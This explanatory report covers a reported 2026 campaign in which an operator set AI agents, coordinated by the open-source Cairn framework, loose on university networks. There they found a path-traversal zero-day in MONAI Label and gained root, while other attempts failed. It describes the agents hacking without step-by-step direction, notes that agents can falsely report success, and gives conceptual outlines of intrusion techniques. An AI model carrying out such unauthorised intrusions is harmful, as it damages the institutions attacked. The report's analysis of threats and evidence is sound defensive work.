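# The medical imaging zero-day found by AI agents in 11 minutes: Amazon's November 2026 account

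## The intrusion and the terms needed to follow it

On 20 November 2026 Amazon's threat intelligence team, which tracks hackers and their tools, published an account of an attack on universities in East Asia in which AI agents did most of the hacking. CJ Moses, the chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, presented the findings. As Greig reported in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (2026), an unidentified operator gave the agents a set of network addresses and a goal, "obtain shell access", and did not direct each step. Most of the attempts failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without getting in, and elsewhere they tried more than 30,000 combinations of username and password, none of which worked. They succeeded against a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical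 scans, in which they found a flaw that nobody had publicly reported. About 11 minutes after they began to map the program, they could write files on the server. In a later session they gained root access, the highest level of control over a computer.

Amazon could reconstruct these events because the operator had left the control server open to the internet. That server ran Cairn, the open-source framework that coordinated the agents. Amazon did not name the medical program, but Reed (2026) notes in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that the maintainers of MONAI Label, who look after its code and releases, identified it as the program in a notice on the code-sharing site GitHub. Amazon also declined to name the universities or their country, saying only that they are outside mainland China. It believes the operator used the same flaw to enter a second university's network, but according to The Hacker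 News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), it has not confirmed this.

Some press coverage confused the stages of the attack. Reed singles out a headline in which the trade publication Dark Reading reported that the agents had reached root in 11 minutes, when at that point they could only write files. These are very different levels of access, and readers need a few terms to understand the difference.

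### Agents and penetration tests

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions with software tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. A chatbot can explain how to search a network for weak points, but an agent can run the search itself and repeat this cycle many times without a person looking at the output. One of the failed operations against the universities ran to 148 actions in sequence. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, contrasts agents with older programs, both traditional software that executes fixed instructions and generative AI that answers a prompt and leaves people to review the answer and decide how to use it.

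Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find weaknesses that a real intruder could use. A company can hire testers or run a testing tool of its own. Ordinary security scanners flag code or settings that resemble known problems, while a penetration test confirms whether something is "actually exploitable", as AWS puts it in describing its own testing service. Amazon describes Cairn as a framework for this kind of work. Using the same software on a network without its owner's permission is a criminal intrusion.

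### The kind of flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker uses before the program's maintainers know of it or have a fix. The name refers to the number of days the maintainers have had to prepare. Users have no update to install that would protect them. Even a simple programming mistake can be a zero-day if the maintainers have not noticed it.

Amazon has "high confidence" that the MONAI Label flaw was a zero-day. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon Says Chinese-Nexus Hackers Used Cairn AI Agents* (2026) quotes Amazon's explanation that it found no earlier fix, issue, advisory or mention in vulnerability databases. This is good evidence that nobody had published the flaw. The maintainers could still have received a private report, though there is no public evidence of one.

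The flaw was a path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. Many programs store files from their users in one folder. If a program uses a name supplied by the user to decide where to save a file, and does not check the resulting location, the user can supply a name that leads to another part of the computer. In some programs this lets an outsider read private files, but in MONAI Label it let an outsider add new ones.

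### Writing a file, running commands and having root

File write is the ability to place files on a server. Shell access is the ability to run commands on a computer through its shell, the program that carries them out. Root access is the highest level of privilege on a computer, and is named after root, the administrator's account on Linux and similar systems.

Suppose an office clerk files letters from the public in whatever cabinet the envelope names, without checking that it is the one for incoming post. A visitor can then get a sheet of paper into the personnel files by writing "personnel files" on the envelope. This is a path traversal, and it gives the visitor file write. The visitor has put a paper where it should not be, but has not opened a drawer, read a page or given anyone an order.

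If the visitor wins over an employee who will do whatever he asks, he has the equivalent of shell access. He can have letters copied, altered or shredded, but only in the rooms that the employee's key opens. Root access is like having the building manager's master key, which lets its holder enter every room, change the locks, cut keys for other people and tear pages out of the visitors' book.

An attacker who can write files to a computer may also be able to run commands on it, by writing to a file that the computer treats as code or settings. Those commands run with the permissions of the account that processes the file. On the university's server, the agents obtained a root shell, which gave them full control of the machine. The Hacker News notes that an attack on another MONAI Label server might yield less, since the result depends on how its owners run it and what its account on the machine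 is allowed to do.

After 11 minutes, the agents had found the flaw and shown that it could be exploited, but they did not yet have the shell access the operator had asked for.

### What MONAI Label is

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of image slices that together make up a three-dimensional picture, called a volume. To train a model to find the spleen in a volume, researchers need volumes in which somebody has already marked it. Marking organs slice by slice is slow, and the clinicians best able to do it have little time. *MONAI Label* (Diaz-Pinto, Alle and colleagues, 2022) presents a program of the same name meant to reduce this work. The user opens a scan in a viewer, and a model on the server proposes an outline. The user corrects it with a few clicks or scribbles and sends it back, and the server retrains the model on the corrected scans. The server can also rank the remaining scans by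 how uncertain the model is about them, so that the clinician labels the hardest ones first.

Diaz-Pinto and colleagues tested this on a public set of 41 CT volumes of the spleen. In the first stage, each of the 11 volumes took about 25 minutes to label. By the fourth stage, when the model had learned from the earlier labels, a volume took between 1 and 2.5 minutes, compared with roughly 12.5 minutes using a conventional contour tool. Training time rose from 90 minutes in the first stage to 360 in the fourth, but they left it out of the comparison because they did not count it as part of the labelling. The program therefore saves specialists' time but uses hours of computer time, which partly explains the kind of computer it runs on.

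The developers belong to Project MONAI (Medical Open Network for AI), which the chipmaker NVIDIA and King's College London started and other universities and companies have since joined. The project publishes several separate programs with similar names. MONAI Core, the best known, is a code library for training medical imaging models. MONAI Deploy helps developers turn a finished model into an application for clinical use. The flaw was in MONAI Label, the labelling server, so a team that trains its models with MONAI Core alone does not run the affected program. MONAI Label also has a smaller following. On GitHub, where users can star projects that interest them, it has about 850 stars and MONAI Core has about 8,300, though stars are a poor measure of installations.

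Its users are mostly research groups at universities and teaching hospitals. When NVIDIA announced the first version, it described a team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that had built an application for outlining the leaflets of heart valves in ultrasound images. Diaz-Pinto and colleagues report that the Neurosurgical Atlas, a project that produces material for planning brain surgery, labelled 220 brain lesions with the program and cut labelling time by 50% to 80%. In August 2026, a month before the attack, Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues published *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*. They work at hospitals and a medical university in Romania, and used the program on CT scans of the air-filled spaces in the base of the skull.

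A university has practical reasons to put such a program on a powerful shared server. Project MONAI's *Installation* guide calls for a machine with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models, and the larger imaging models need a lot of graphics memory. Few researchers have such a machine on their desks. MathWorks' *Get Started with MONAI Label in Medical Image Labeler*, a guide for users of its imaging software, suggests connecting to a remote server when a team shares a graphics machine or when the local one runs out of memory. Project MONAI's *MONAI Label* page also advertises that several users can label images on one shared server while the models retrain.

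The convenience has a cost. A shared server has to accept connections and files over a network, and The Hacker News reports that MONAI Label asks for no login unless an administrator turns that feature on. Behind a university's firewall this may do little harm. On a server that outsiders can reach, anyone who finds it can send it files. (A university "graphics server" also turns up in accounts of the failed attempts. As Constantin (2026) makes clear in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, that was a different target, on which the agents guessed passwords to no effect.)

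MONAI Label is research software. Its developers state in the installation guide that deploying the server for production use, meaning routine service that others depend on, is outside the project's scope. Even so, Diaz-Pinto and colleagues describe a stroke service at an Australian hospital that planned to use a model trained with MONAI Label during emergency assessments. But the intrusions in Amazon's account took place at universities, and neither Greig nor Bot Mutiny reports any harm to patients or theft of scans, or describes what images the server held.

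### Chronology

A security advisory is the maintainers' public notice of a flaw, the versions it affects and the remedy. A CVE record is the flaw's entry in a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number, in this case CVE-2026-133968. The KEV catalog is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Constantin gives the dates of the attack and its discovery, and The Hacker News gives the date of the source code fix. Ferris (2026), in *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own*, gives the date of the advisory and treats it as the date of the patch. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives the date of the CVE record, and Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) gives the dates of CISA's actions.

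- 8 September 2026: The operator's campaign against the universities begins. It lasts about 48 hours.
- 10 September: Amazon's analysts find the operator's Cairn server.
- 19 October: The maintainers of MONAI Label merge a fix into the program's source code.
- 18 November: The maintainers publish their security advisory.
- 20 November: Amazon publishes its account, and the CVE record appears.
- 23 November: CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog.
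- 26 November: CISA's deadline for US federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw expires.

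## How Amazon found the attacker's records and whom it blames

Nearly everything the public knows about this attack comes from one computer, the operator's Cairn server, which had been left open to the internet without a login. Amazon's analysts found it on 10 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the analysts could read the operator's project settings, the prompts the operator had typed and the AI agents' output.

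Investigators rarely see an attacker's own records. They usually work backwards from traces left on a victim's computer. Amazon also runs MadPot, a network of machines set up as decoy targets. AWS reports that in October and early November 2026 these decoys received requests from agents running on ARTEX, another open-source framework, and that the requests included some of the agents' working memory. A decoy receives only what an attacker sends to it, while the Cairn server also held the operator's instructions.

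### What the records can establish

Amazon's main claim is that the operator set a goal and left the agents to choose their own steps. Amazon could not confirm this from a university's logs, because a command looks the same whether a person or a program chose it. But on the Cairn server, Amazon could compare what the operator had typed with what the agents then did.

The records also let Amazon put the agents' actions in order and time them. The figure of about 11 minutes presumably comes from the server's timestamps. A clock error of several hours would not change the figure, because it would shift the start and end times equally.

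The agents' output needs more careful reading because language models sometimes generate false reports of success. An agent's report that it has gained root access is therefore weak evidence on its own, while a reply from the attacked machine is much stronger. Amazon would have had reason to look for such replies, but the press accounts give its conclusions without the underlying output, so outsiders cannot check which kind of evidence supports each one.

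The evidence that the flaw exists is stronger. The maintainers' advisory describes a flaw of the same kind and, as Reed notes, credits the report to AWS's disclosure account. This confirms that the program had a real weakness, but not what the agents did with it in September.

### What the records leave out

The operator did some of the work on other machines. In one session, the operator gave the agents a proxy that relayed their traffic into a second university's network. The Cairn records contain the instruction to use the proxy, but apparently not the break-in that made it possible. Because the second university ran the same vulnerable software, Amazon believes the operator used the new flaw there. That is a reasonable inference, but the operator could also have used a stolen password or some other flaw. Greig nevertheless states Amazon's inference as fact.

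Neither Greig nor Bot Mutiny reports how the operator chose the target addresses. The method matters for identifying the operator, because someone who picked universities for their research would produce a different list from someone who searched a region for poorly protected machines.

Amazon could see little of what happened inside the universities. An agent's output includes whatever the target sends back, but it does not show whether an alarm went off or an administrator noticed, or what an intruder did later by another route. The universities were not AWS customers, so Amazon lacked the logs it might have had for machines in its own cloud.

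The length of the campaign is also uncertain. Amazon puts its end at about the time the analysts found the server. The agents may have finished their work by then, or the operator may have noticed the analysts and moved elsewhere. The attack may also have continued beyond the point where Amazon's copy of the records stops.

Because the server had no login, some outsiders who could read it might also have been able to type instructions into it. No published account suggests that anyone did, and the consistent goal and targets point to a single operator. The records show what was typed into Cairn, but Amazon still has to infer who typed it.

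### The unnamed model and the lack of outside review

Amazon has not publicly named the language model that drove the agents. If the operator used a commercial service, the company behind it may have account details, payment records and its own copy of the prompts. If the operator ran an openly available model on private machines, no company would have such records.

A different leak shows that records of this kind can identify which AI model an attacker used. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker whose agent had exposed its whole working environment by starting a file server in its own home directory. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* lists the contents, which included target lists, the history of typed commands and full logs of the AI's sessions. Unit 42 could tell that the attacker relied on the Chinese model DeepSeek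 and had tested four others, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. It also counted ten interactions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, most of them checks that the connection worked. But it could not confirm whether the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, because the attacker had turned off Codex's conversation log.

Amazon may have withheld the name of the model the agents used, or the Cairn records may not include it. Either way, the case is poor evidence about any particular model's abilities.

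Nobody outside Amazon has published an examination of the records. The technology site KBY Technologies, in *Amazon*, cautioned on 21 November that almost all of the story came from Amazon, and that the site had seen no independent analysis of the server. Four days later Reed was still relying on Amazon for what happened on the server, though he had other sources for the flaw. Reed adds that Amazon published two internet addresses. Other organisations can search their logs for these, but cannot use them to check how Amazon read the prompts. The server was open to everyone, so another researcher may have a copy of its contents, but nobody has come forward with one.

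### The case for a Chinese link

Amazon attributes the attack "with moderate confidence" to a "Chinese-nexus" actor but does not name a group. It cites the operator's use of Simplified Chinese in the prompts, timestamps in China Standard Time, and the targeting of universities that it considers likely to be of strategic interest to China.

Security companies borrowed their terms for confidence from intelligence agencies. American agencies use "moderate confidence" for information that is credible and plausible, but not good enough or not well enough corroborated for high confidence. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, so it cannot be converted into a probability such as 60%. Amazon used "high confidence" for its judgement that the flaw was a zero-day, so it evidently chose the lower level here deliberately.

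"Nexus" means a connection, so a Chinese-nexus actor could be an intelligence officer, a contractor who sells stolen data to a ministry, or a criminal working from China. To hold the Chinese government responsible, Amazon would need evidence that officials ordered the attack, paid for it or knowingly used its results. Investigators sometimes make that case by matching an attacker's servers and tools to those of a known state unit, but Amazon has not published any such match for this attack.

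Amazon did not link the university attack to a government, though it has done so in other cases. AWS describes the hacking group APT29 as associated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, and in 2025 it called a long campaign against Western infrastructure "state-sponsored". In another case study, AWS wrote that it suspected the group Imperial Kitten of working for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

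Other reports have used narrower labels than "Chinese-nexus". When an attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls, AWS described the attacker as "Russian-speaking" and financially motivated. The security firm Hunt.io used similar wording in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), about a campaign across Asia whose targets included the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. "Chinese-speaking" describes only the operator's language, which an analyst can observe directly. By using "nexus", Amazon also asserted a link to China, and the evidence for that link has to come mostly from the choice of targets.

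### How well the evidence holds up

The prompts were written in Simplified Chinese, which is good evidence that the operator reads Chinese. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China and Singapore, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional characters, so the script fits a mainland operator better than a Taiwanese one. But many people who write Simplified Chinese live outside China, and anyone can have a language model translate a prompt.

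An impostor posing as a Chinese speaker would have had to write in Chinese throughout and hope that an investigator found the server. People usually type working instructions like these in whatever language comes easily to them. But the operator did not have to type much. A hacker who works by hand for two days leaves thousands of commands, notes and typing errors, and it is hard to keep up a disguise through all of them. An operator who delegates the attack to agents has less to fake and gives analysts fewer slips to catch.

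The clock setting adds little to this. China Standard Time is eight hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time, as are the clocks in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, and changing the setting on a computer takes a few seconds. The sources also differ on where the setting was. Bot Mutiny and KBY Technologies place it in the scripts, whereas the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *疑中國駭客只下達簡單指令 AI代理自主發現零日漏洞、攻陷大學伺服器* (2026), places it in the records of the programs' execution. If an AI agent wrote the scripts, it may have picked a Chinese time zone just because the prompts were in Chinese, and the setting would then add nothing to the evidence of the language. Even if a person chose the setting, somebody who writes Chinese is more likely than others to use Chinese time, so the two clues are not independent.

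Analysts often learn more from an attacker's working hours than from the clock setting. Over several months, a team's start times, lunch breaks and absences on national holidays reveal a good deal about where it lives. Agents obscure this pattern because they can work through the night without a break. When the operator typed prompts might still be informative, but 48 hours is too short to reveal a routine.

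Reed considers the targeting the strongest of the three clues, because language and clock settings are easy to plant. He is right that targeting is harder to fake, since an impostor has to attack real universities, but it also has the most possible explanations. Universities hold research that a foreign government may want, but their powerful computers, many users and loosely managed servers also attract ordinary criminals. Even the absence of mainland targets is ambiguous, because a criminal living in China has good reason to leave Chinese institutions alone.

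Reed points out that Amazon inferred that the universities were "likely of strategic interest". Readers cannot test this inference without knowing which universities they were. A laboratory that works on advanced chips would support it far better than a general medical faculty. If the operator simply searched for exposed machines, the universities' identities would be weak evidence of strategic interest.

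The software does not help identify the operator, because Cairn is open to anyone and both criminals and suspected spies have used it. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes its use against quite different targets. Google has also seen attackers use Cairn. As Reed says, this supports Amazon's account of the tool but not its attribution of the attack.

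All three published clues come from the same server. If the operator staged its contents, the language and the clock would both be misleading, and the choice of targets might have been staged too. Amazon may have evidence it has not released. A Chinese-speaking operator is the most likely explanation of the public evidence, and a link to China is plausible. It is unclear whether the Chinese state had any part in the attack, and moderate confidence seems about the most that this evidence can support.

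### Headlines and the response from Beijing

Much of the coverage sounds more certain than Amazon did. Greig refers to "Chinese hackers" in his headline and opening sentence, although he later describes the clues. Kovacs (2026) uses "China-Linked Hackers" in the headline of *Amazon*. In *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026), IANS gives the confidence level in the text but then writes that the clues "established" the Chinese connection. 自由時報 and KBY Technologies more cautiously put "suspected" in their headlines, and Constantin left nationality out of hers.

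The headline of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026) refers to "Chinese AI Hackers", and the page title of Kovacs's article refers to "Chinese AI Agents". Both phrases could suggest that the AI itself was Chinese. Amazon's attribution concerns the person or group who instructed the agents. Because Amazon didn't name a model, the public has no basis for saying which country the AI came from.

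The Chinese government does not appear to have responded. Bot Mutiny had seen no reply from Chinese authorities by 21 November, and Reed had found no denial as of 25 November. The silence is weak evidence of anything, because the accusation came from a company, named no Chinese agency and, as KBY Technologies points out, was not an official statement by any government.

China usually responds when the American government accuses it of hacking. In August 2026 American authorities seized domains belonging to two hacking platforms and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group they called QTFY. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the response of foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian. He said that China "firmly opposes hacking and combats it in accordance with the law", called the American statement unsupported by evidence, and accused the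 US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center.

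## How Cairn works and who else has used it

Cairn, the program that Amazon found on the operator's server, is free for anyone to download. A developer who publishes on GitHub as oritera released it around April 2026. SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, shows it had 1,212 stars within about a month, more than MONAI Label has gathered in total.

According to Bot Mutiny, Amazon calls Cairn a research and problem-solving engine for defenders. The developer's page, *Cairn*, describes it more broadly as a general-purpose problem solver, with penetration testing as one of several uses. Zeljka Zorz (2026) notes in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the research group Cisco Talos has an unrelated framework called CAIRN, which hunts for malware that uses AI.

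### Searching a maze without a map

The user gives Cairn a starting point and a goal, both in plain language. In a penetration test, the starting point is a computer or network and the goal is some level of access to it. Several AI agents then search for a path from one to the other, "through an unknown state space" in the developer's words.

A state is a description of how things stand at one moment. A state space is the set of all possible states, together with the moves between them. In a sliding-tile puzzle, each arrangement of the tiles is a state and each slide is a move. The puzzle has a great many states, but its rules are fixed, so a computer can work out the result of any slide in advance. In a maze, the state space is unknown to someone who has just walked in. They know where they are standing and would recognise the exit, but they learn where a passage leads only by walking down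 it.

Suppose several people enter the maze together and share one map, which they fill in as they go. One marks a dead end. Another marks the passage they will explore next, so nobody else wastes time on it. A friend watching from a tower can write a tip in the margin. The walkers never need to speak, because each reads the map before choosing a turn.

Cairn's agents work in much the same way. Their shared map, which the developer calls a blackboard, holds facts that agents have found, "intents" that they have chosen but not yet explored, and hints that a person can add at any time. An agent reads the whole board and decides whether the goal has been met. If not, it proposes new directions. An agent then explores one of them and writes the result on the board as a fact, so the next choice takes it into account. No agent has a fixed job, such as guessing passwords, and the agents do not send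 each other messages.

A penetration test has far too many possible moves to try them all, so Cairn relies on a language model to pick the promising ones. It has no model of its own and hands the work to existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. How well Cairn performs therefore depends on the model behind the agent, so it can improve as models improve, without changes to Cairn itself.

The maze comparison is imperfect because an action against a live server can change it, break it or set off an alarm, and a well-kept server may offer no way in. Mistakes on the board can also spread. If an agent misreads a reply and reports a success, the others may build on it. The developer defines a fact as a confirmed finding, but the agent that did the work also reports the result. The developer describes the central server as keeping the record consistent, which does not mean it checks whether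 entries are true.

### The contest in which Cairn made its name

The developer's evidence that the design works comes from a hacking contest for AI systems, which was run by the Chinese technology company Tencent and drew 610 teams. The developer reports that Cairn finished third overall, although it was the only entry to solve all 54 problems. The page gives no reason for the ranking, but contests of this kind often award points for speed. The complete system apparently ran for the first time at four o'clock that morning, with no tuning and no specialised hacking tools.

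This is a strong result for an untested program, but a contest is an easier setting than a real system. The organisers build a way into every problem and usually provide a clear signal when a contestant has found it. The universities' servers had no guaranteed way in, and most of the attempts on them failed.

The developer suggests that vulnerability research and mathematical proof have the same form as penetration testing, with a known start, a clear test of success and an unknown path between them. The developer may be right, but the page gives results only for the contest, so for now "general-purpose" describes Cairn's design more than its record.

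### Card thefts from online shops

On 22 September 2026, two months before Amazon's account, Gambit Security published the first detailed report of criminals using Cairn. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who had been attacking online retailers since July with three open-source programs. Strix looked for weaknesses, Cairn tried to break in, and an agent called Hermes ran the campaign and did some of the hacking. Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects in Cairn and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Gambit traced more than 600,000 stolen card records to two companies and found that the operator had planted card-stealing code on five companies' websites.

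Gambit had recovered one of the operator's servers, which held stolen data as well as the tools. Its researchers also found the card-stealing code on live shop websites, or traces of it in the records of services that scan the web. For the rest, they relied on logs and the agents' own reports of success. Sela accepts that such reports can be wrong, but gave them some credence because the stolen data and infected websites had confirmed a substantial part of them. This is stronger evidence than Amazon has published for the universities.

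Dividing 27 by 105 would not give a reliable success rate for Cairn, because Gambit could examine only 48 of the projects, and Strix and Hermes did part of the work. Somebody, presumably the operator, had deleted the other 57 projects, which may have been failures the operator cleared away or successes the operator wanted to hide.

The $25 in the title comes from the operator's own cost review, which gave a mean of $25.46 over 101 completed scans. That is roughly what it costs to attack a company, and getting into one must cost more. The figure also leaves out the operator's time. Sela describes the campaign as almost entirely unattended, yet the operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes, or only a few for each target. Most were short instructions to start an attack or take some next step.

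Accounts of the report disagree about whether Gambit tied this operator to China. The report quotes prompts in Chinese and mentions a Chinese-language persona that the operator had loaded into Hermes. But Sela calls the operator, who steals card numbers, financially motivated, and Reed, who read the report on Gambit's site, confirms that it names no state.

Gambit's report led NorForge, an AI security company, to look for other Cairn servers that their owners had left open. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports more than 20 control panels that NorForge judged likely to be malicious. Fourteen of them belonged to one Chinese-language cluster with over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Its operators seemed to want lasting access to shops and payment systems. Amazon's discovery looks less like luck, since plenty of others who ran Cairn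 had also left their servers open.

Snorre saw no obvious state activity on the panels, but adds that state hackers presumably know how to secure a dashboard. The same caution applies to Gambit's and Amazon's findings, because researchers who study Cairn through exposed servers mostly see careless operators.

NorForge's largest cluster resembles Gambit's operator in language, targets and apparent motive. They could be the same people, so the two sets of figures may overlap and can't safely be added together. The day after NorForge's report, Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counted at least three groups of attackers using Cairn for lasting access and theft. Some of those 100-plus victims may also be in Gambit's count.

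### Chip makers, campaigners and aerospace companies

Unit 42 documented attacks on a different set of targets, and *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) summarises its findings. In August and September 2026, attackers used Cairn in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or took data at 10. Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups. Each operation lasted between 20 minutes and more than 50 hours.

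Unit 42 assesses with moderate confidence that this was China-linked intelligence collection, and believes that one person or a small team ran all of it. The targets support the intelligence explanation better than Amazon's unnamed universities support Amazon's own view. A government may want to know whom a human rights group talks to, while a thief has little to gain from breaking into one. An American teachers' union fits less neatly, because Cairn's logs recorded access to more than a million members' records, which a criminal could also sell.

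The operation was less automatic than its speed suggests. According to Mirko Zorz, one task against a semiconductor equipment supplier already included shared passwords for several of the company's sites, so someone had gathered information beforehand. The attackers also appear to have compared models, switching to a stronger version of DeepSeek after a weaker one failed to break into a target.

Google's public evidence is the thinnest. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November, four days before Amazon's account, and deals with the shift from simple prompting to frameworks that run many agents. Greig reports that Google saw attackers use Cairn in intrusions at companies in the American aerospace sector. He does not say how many companies were involved, what the attackers took or how Google recognised the tool. The number of intrusions is also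 unclear, because DiMolfetta's headline, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026), refers to only one.

Zeljka Zorz counts Amazon as the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks that used Cairn. The other three are most likely Gambit, Google and Unit 42. Counting NorForge as well, Amazon was at least the fifth.

### Why a shared tool does not link the operators

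Amazon and Unit 42 both describe attackers with a probable link to China who used Cairn in September. The six days of retail attacks that Gambit charted began on 10 September, the day Amazon's analysts found the server used against the universities. These overlaps could easily lead a reader to conclude that a single group was behind all the campaigns.

Shared use of Cairn does not support that conclusion. Reed looked for any source connecting Gambit's operator with Amazon's and found none. The overlap in dates is also weak evidence, because Cairn had become popular with attackers by then and several were bound to be active in the same week.

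Better evidence would be something strangers are unlikely to share, such as a server, a stolen password or a private change to the software. NorForge grouped its 14 panels because their contents linked them. The attackers Unit 42 described ran a modified copy of Cairn with hacking skills that the public version lacks. If the server in Amazon's case had held the same modified copy, the argument for a single operator would be much stronger, but there is no published report that it did.

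### The comparison with Artex

Cairn is less well known than its rival Artex (also written ARTEX), a framework whose agents Amazon's decoy machines recorded in October and November. Greig reports that the FBI issued a warning about Artex a week before Amazon published its account of Cairn. Attackers have used Artex against financial institutions in South Korea and Japan. Microsoft says that Chinese state-backed hackers also used it to attack ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. The title of *ARTEX and Friends*, a 2026 guide for defenders by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, reflects Artex's standing as the leading example of its type.

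Sela nevertheless told Greig that Cairn is the more significant of the two. Cairn is a general-purpose tool with "no internal structuring for cybersecurity", and Sela thinks a more generic tool is less predictable.

A program built for hacking follows its makers' ideas about how to hack. It might always map a network first, for example, and then try a list of known flaws in a set order. Defenders who have studied one of its attacks know roughly what to expect in the next, and can set alarms for the usual sequence. Cairn leaves the order and the methods to the model, so two attacks may have little in common.

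Gambit's investigation gives this some support. Sela found that Cairn chose its route during each attack and that the methods mostly differed between victims. But the victims' websites also had different weaknesses, so even a more rigid tool would have had to vary its methods. A proper test would run both frameworks many times with the same model against identical copies of a practice network, and measure how much their sequences of actions varied. It would also check whether alarms based on earlier attacks caught later ones, since that is what matters to a defender. Sela cites no such test.

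The model has to be the same in both because it may account for much of the predictability. Language models are trained on the manuals and reports that human hackers read, and they may use the same familiar methods whatever framework they run on. Unit 42's findings suggest this. The attackers it studied relied on weak passwords, faulty login checks and old, published flaws, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume of attacks without making them more complex. The MONAI Label flaw was new, but it also belonged to a well-known class.

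Some attackers also seem to want more structure than Cairn provides. Unit 42's attackers added hacking skills, which are the kind of structure Sela says Cairn lacks, and Gambit's operator paired Cairn with Strix, which is built for penetration testing. Sela is probably right that Cairn's design allows more variety, but it is much less clear that attackers have made use of it. Judging by the known victims alone, Artex is arguably at least as important as Cairn.

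### Who gains from an open tool

Software that finds weaknesses can help both defenders and attackers. The case for publishing it is that defenders can test their own systems before an attacker does. Anyone could read MONAI Label's source code, and an authorised test of one hospital's or university's server might have found the flaw and led to a repair before anyone exploited it. A university that could never afford a team of human testers might well be able to pay a few tens of dollars per server. Defenders can also study an open framework to learn how its agents behave and what traces they leave.

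Alongside the malicious Cairn panels, Snorre found many that seemed to belong to legitimate testers. Those panels were open too, so the testers had exposed their clients' weaknesses to anyone who found them.

The case against is that attackers get the same tool at the same price and need to do less with it. A defender has to test every system, repair what the test finds and sometimes wait for someone else to write the fix, while an attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once. The developer tells users to work only with permission and disclaims responsibility for misuse, but the developer's page describes no check in the software that users have it. Because the code is open, attackers can also alter the tool, as the attackers Unit 42 described did.

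Nobody can say whether attackers or defenders gain more from Cairn. Attacks leave victims and are written up by security companies, while authorised tests usually stay confidential, so the public record is bound to make Cairn look worse than it is. Withdrawing it now would probably achieve little, because copies are already circulating. Greig also mentions similar frameworks, such as CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI.

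Access to models may be a better place to intervene, at least when attackers pay a company for it. Gambit's operator used OpenRouter, a paid service that passes requests on to many models, and spent about $7,000 there in the four weeks to 25 August. Such a company has some chance of noticing what a customer is doing and closing the account, which the developer of a free download cannot do.

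## The failed break-in attempts

Cairn's agents spent far more time on failed attacks against the universities than on successful ones. Amazon described two failed runs. In one, the agents attacked a database server for about 16 hours, and in the other, they guessed passwords for more than six hours.

### Sixteen hours on an open database

The database server ran Redis, a program that keeps data in a computer's memory so that other software can fetch it quickly. Redis can require a password, but this server did not, so the agents could use the database from the start. However, the operator had asked for shell access, and a database normally only stores and returns data, so the agents still needed a way to run commands on the server itself.

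According to Zeljka Zorz, who gives the fullest list, the agents tried to make the database load outside code, break out of the restricted environment where it runs users' scripts, write settings files and corrupt its memory. KBY Technologies calls the agents' methods against the database known techniques. The agents also tried Log4Shell on another service on the same machine. Log4Shell is a flaw in a popular logging library. It became public in December 2021 and works only where administrators have never updated the library.

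The agents had partial success with a second database program on the machine. It had a request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf. The agents used it to map an internal network linking the machine's containers, the isolated environments in which many administrators run their programs. They then tried passwords on a third database, a remote login service and other programs, but none worked.

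The agents took 148 actions in 16 hours, an average of one every six and a half minutes. A person could match that pace, but an action might be one command or a script containing hundreds, and the average includes time spent waiting for the model and the server. The pace must also have varied between runs, because at the average rate the agents would have completed fewer than two actions in the 11 minutes of the successful run, when they had to map a program, find a weak point, test it and write a file.

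The press accounts differ on what the 16 hours cover. Greig and Bot Mutiny count the Log4Shell attempt among the 148 actions, but KBY Technologies says that this attempt, the network mapping and the password attempts came after the 148 actions, which would mean the whole run lasted longer than 16 hours. Greig and Bot Mutiny are probably right, since they agree with each other and both quote Amazon's post at length.

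The run failed only in that the agents did not get a shell. Someone who can connect to an open database can often read, change or delete its contents. None of the press accounts describes what this database contained or reports whether the agents copied any of it, so the university could have lost data even though Amazon counts the operation as unsuccessful.

### Thirty thousand guesses

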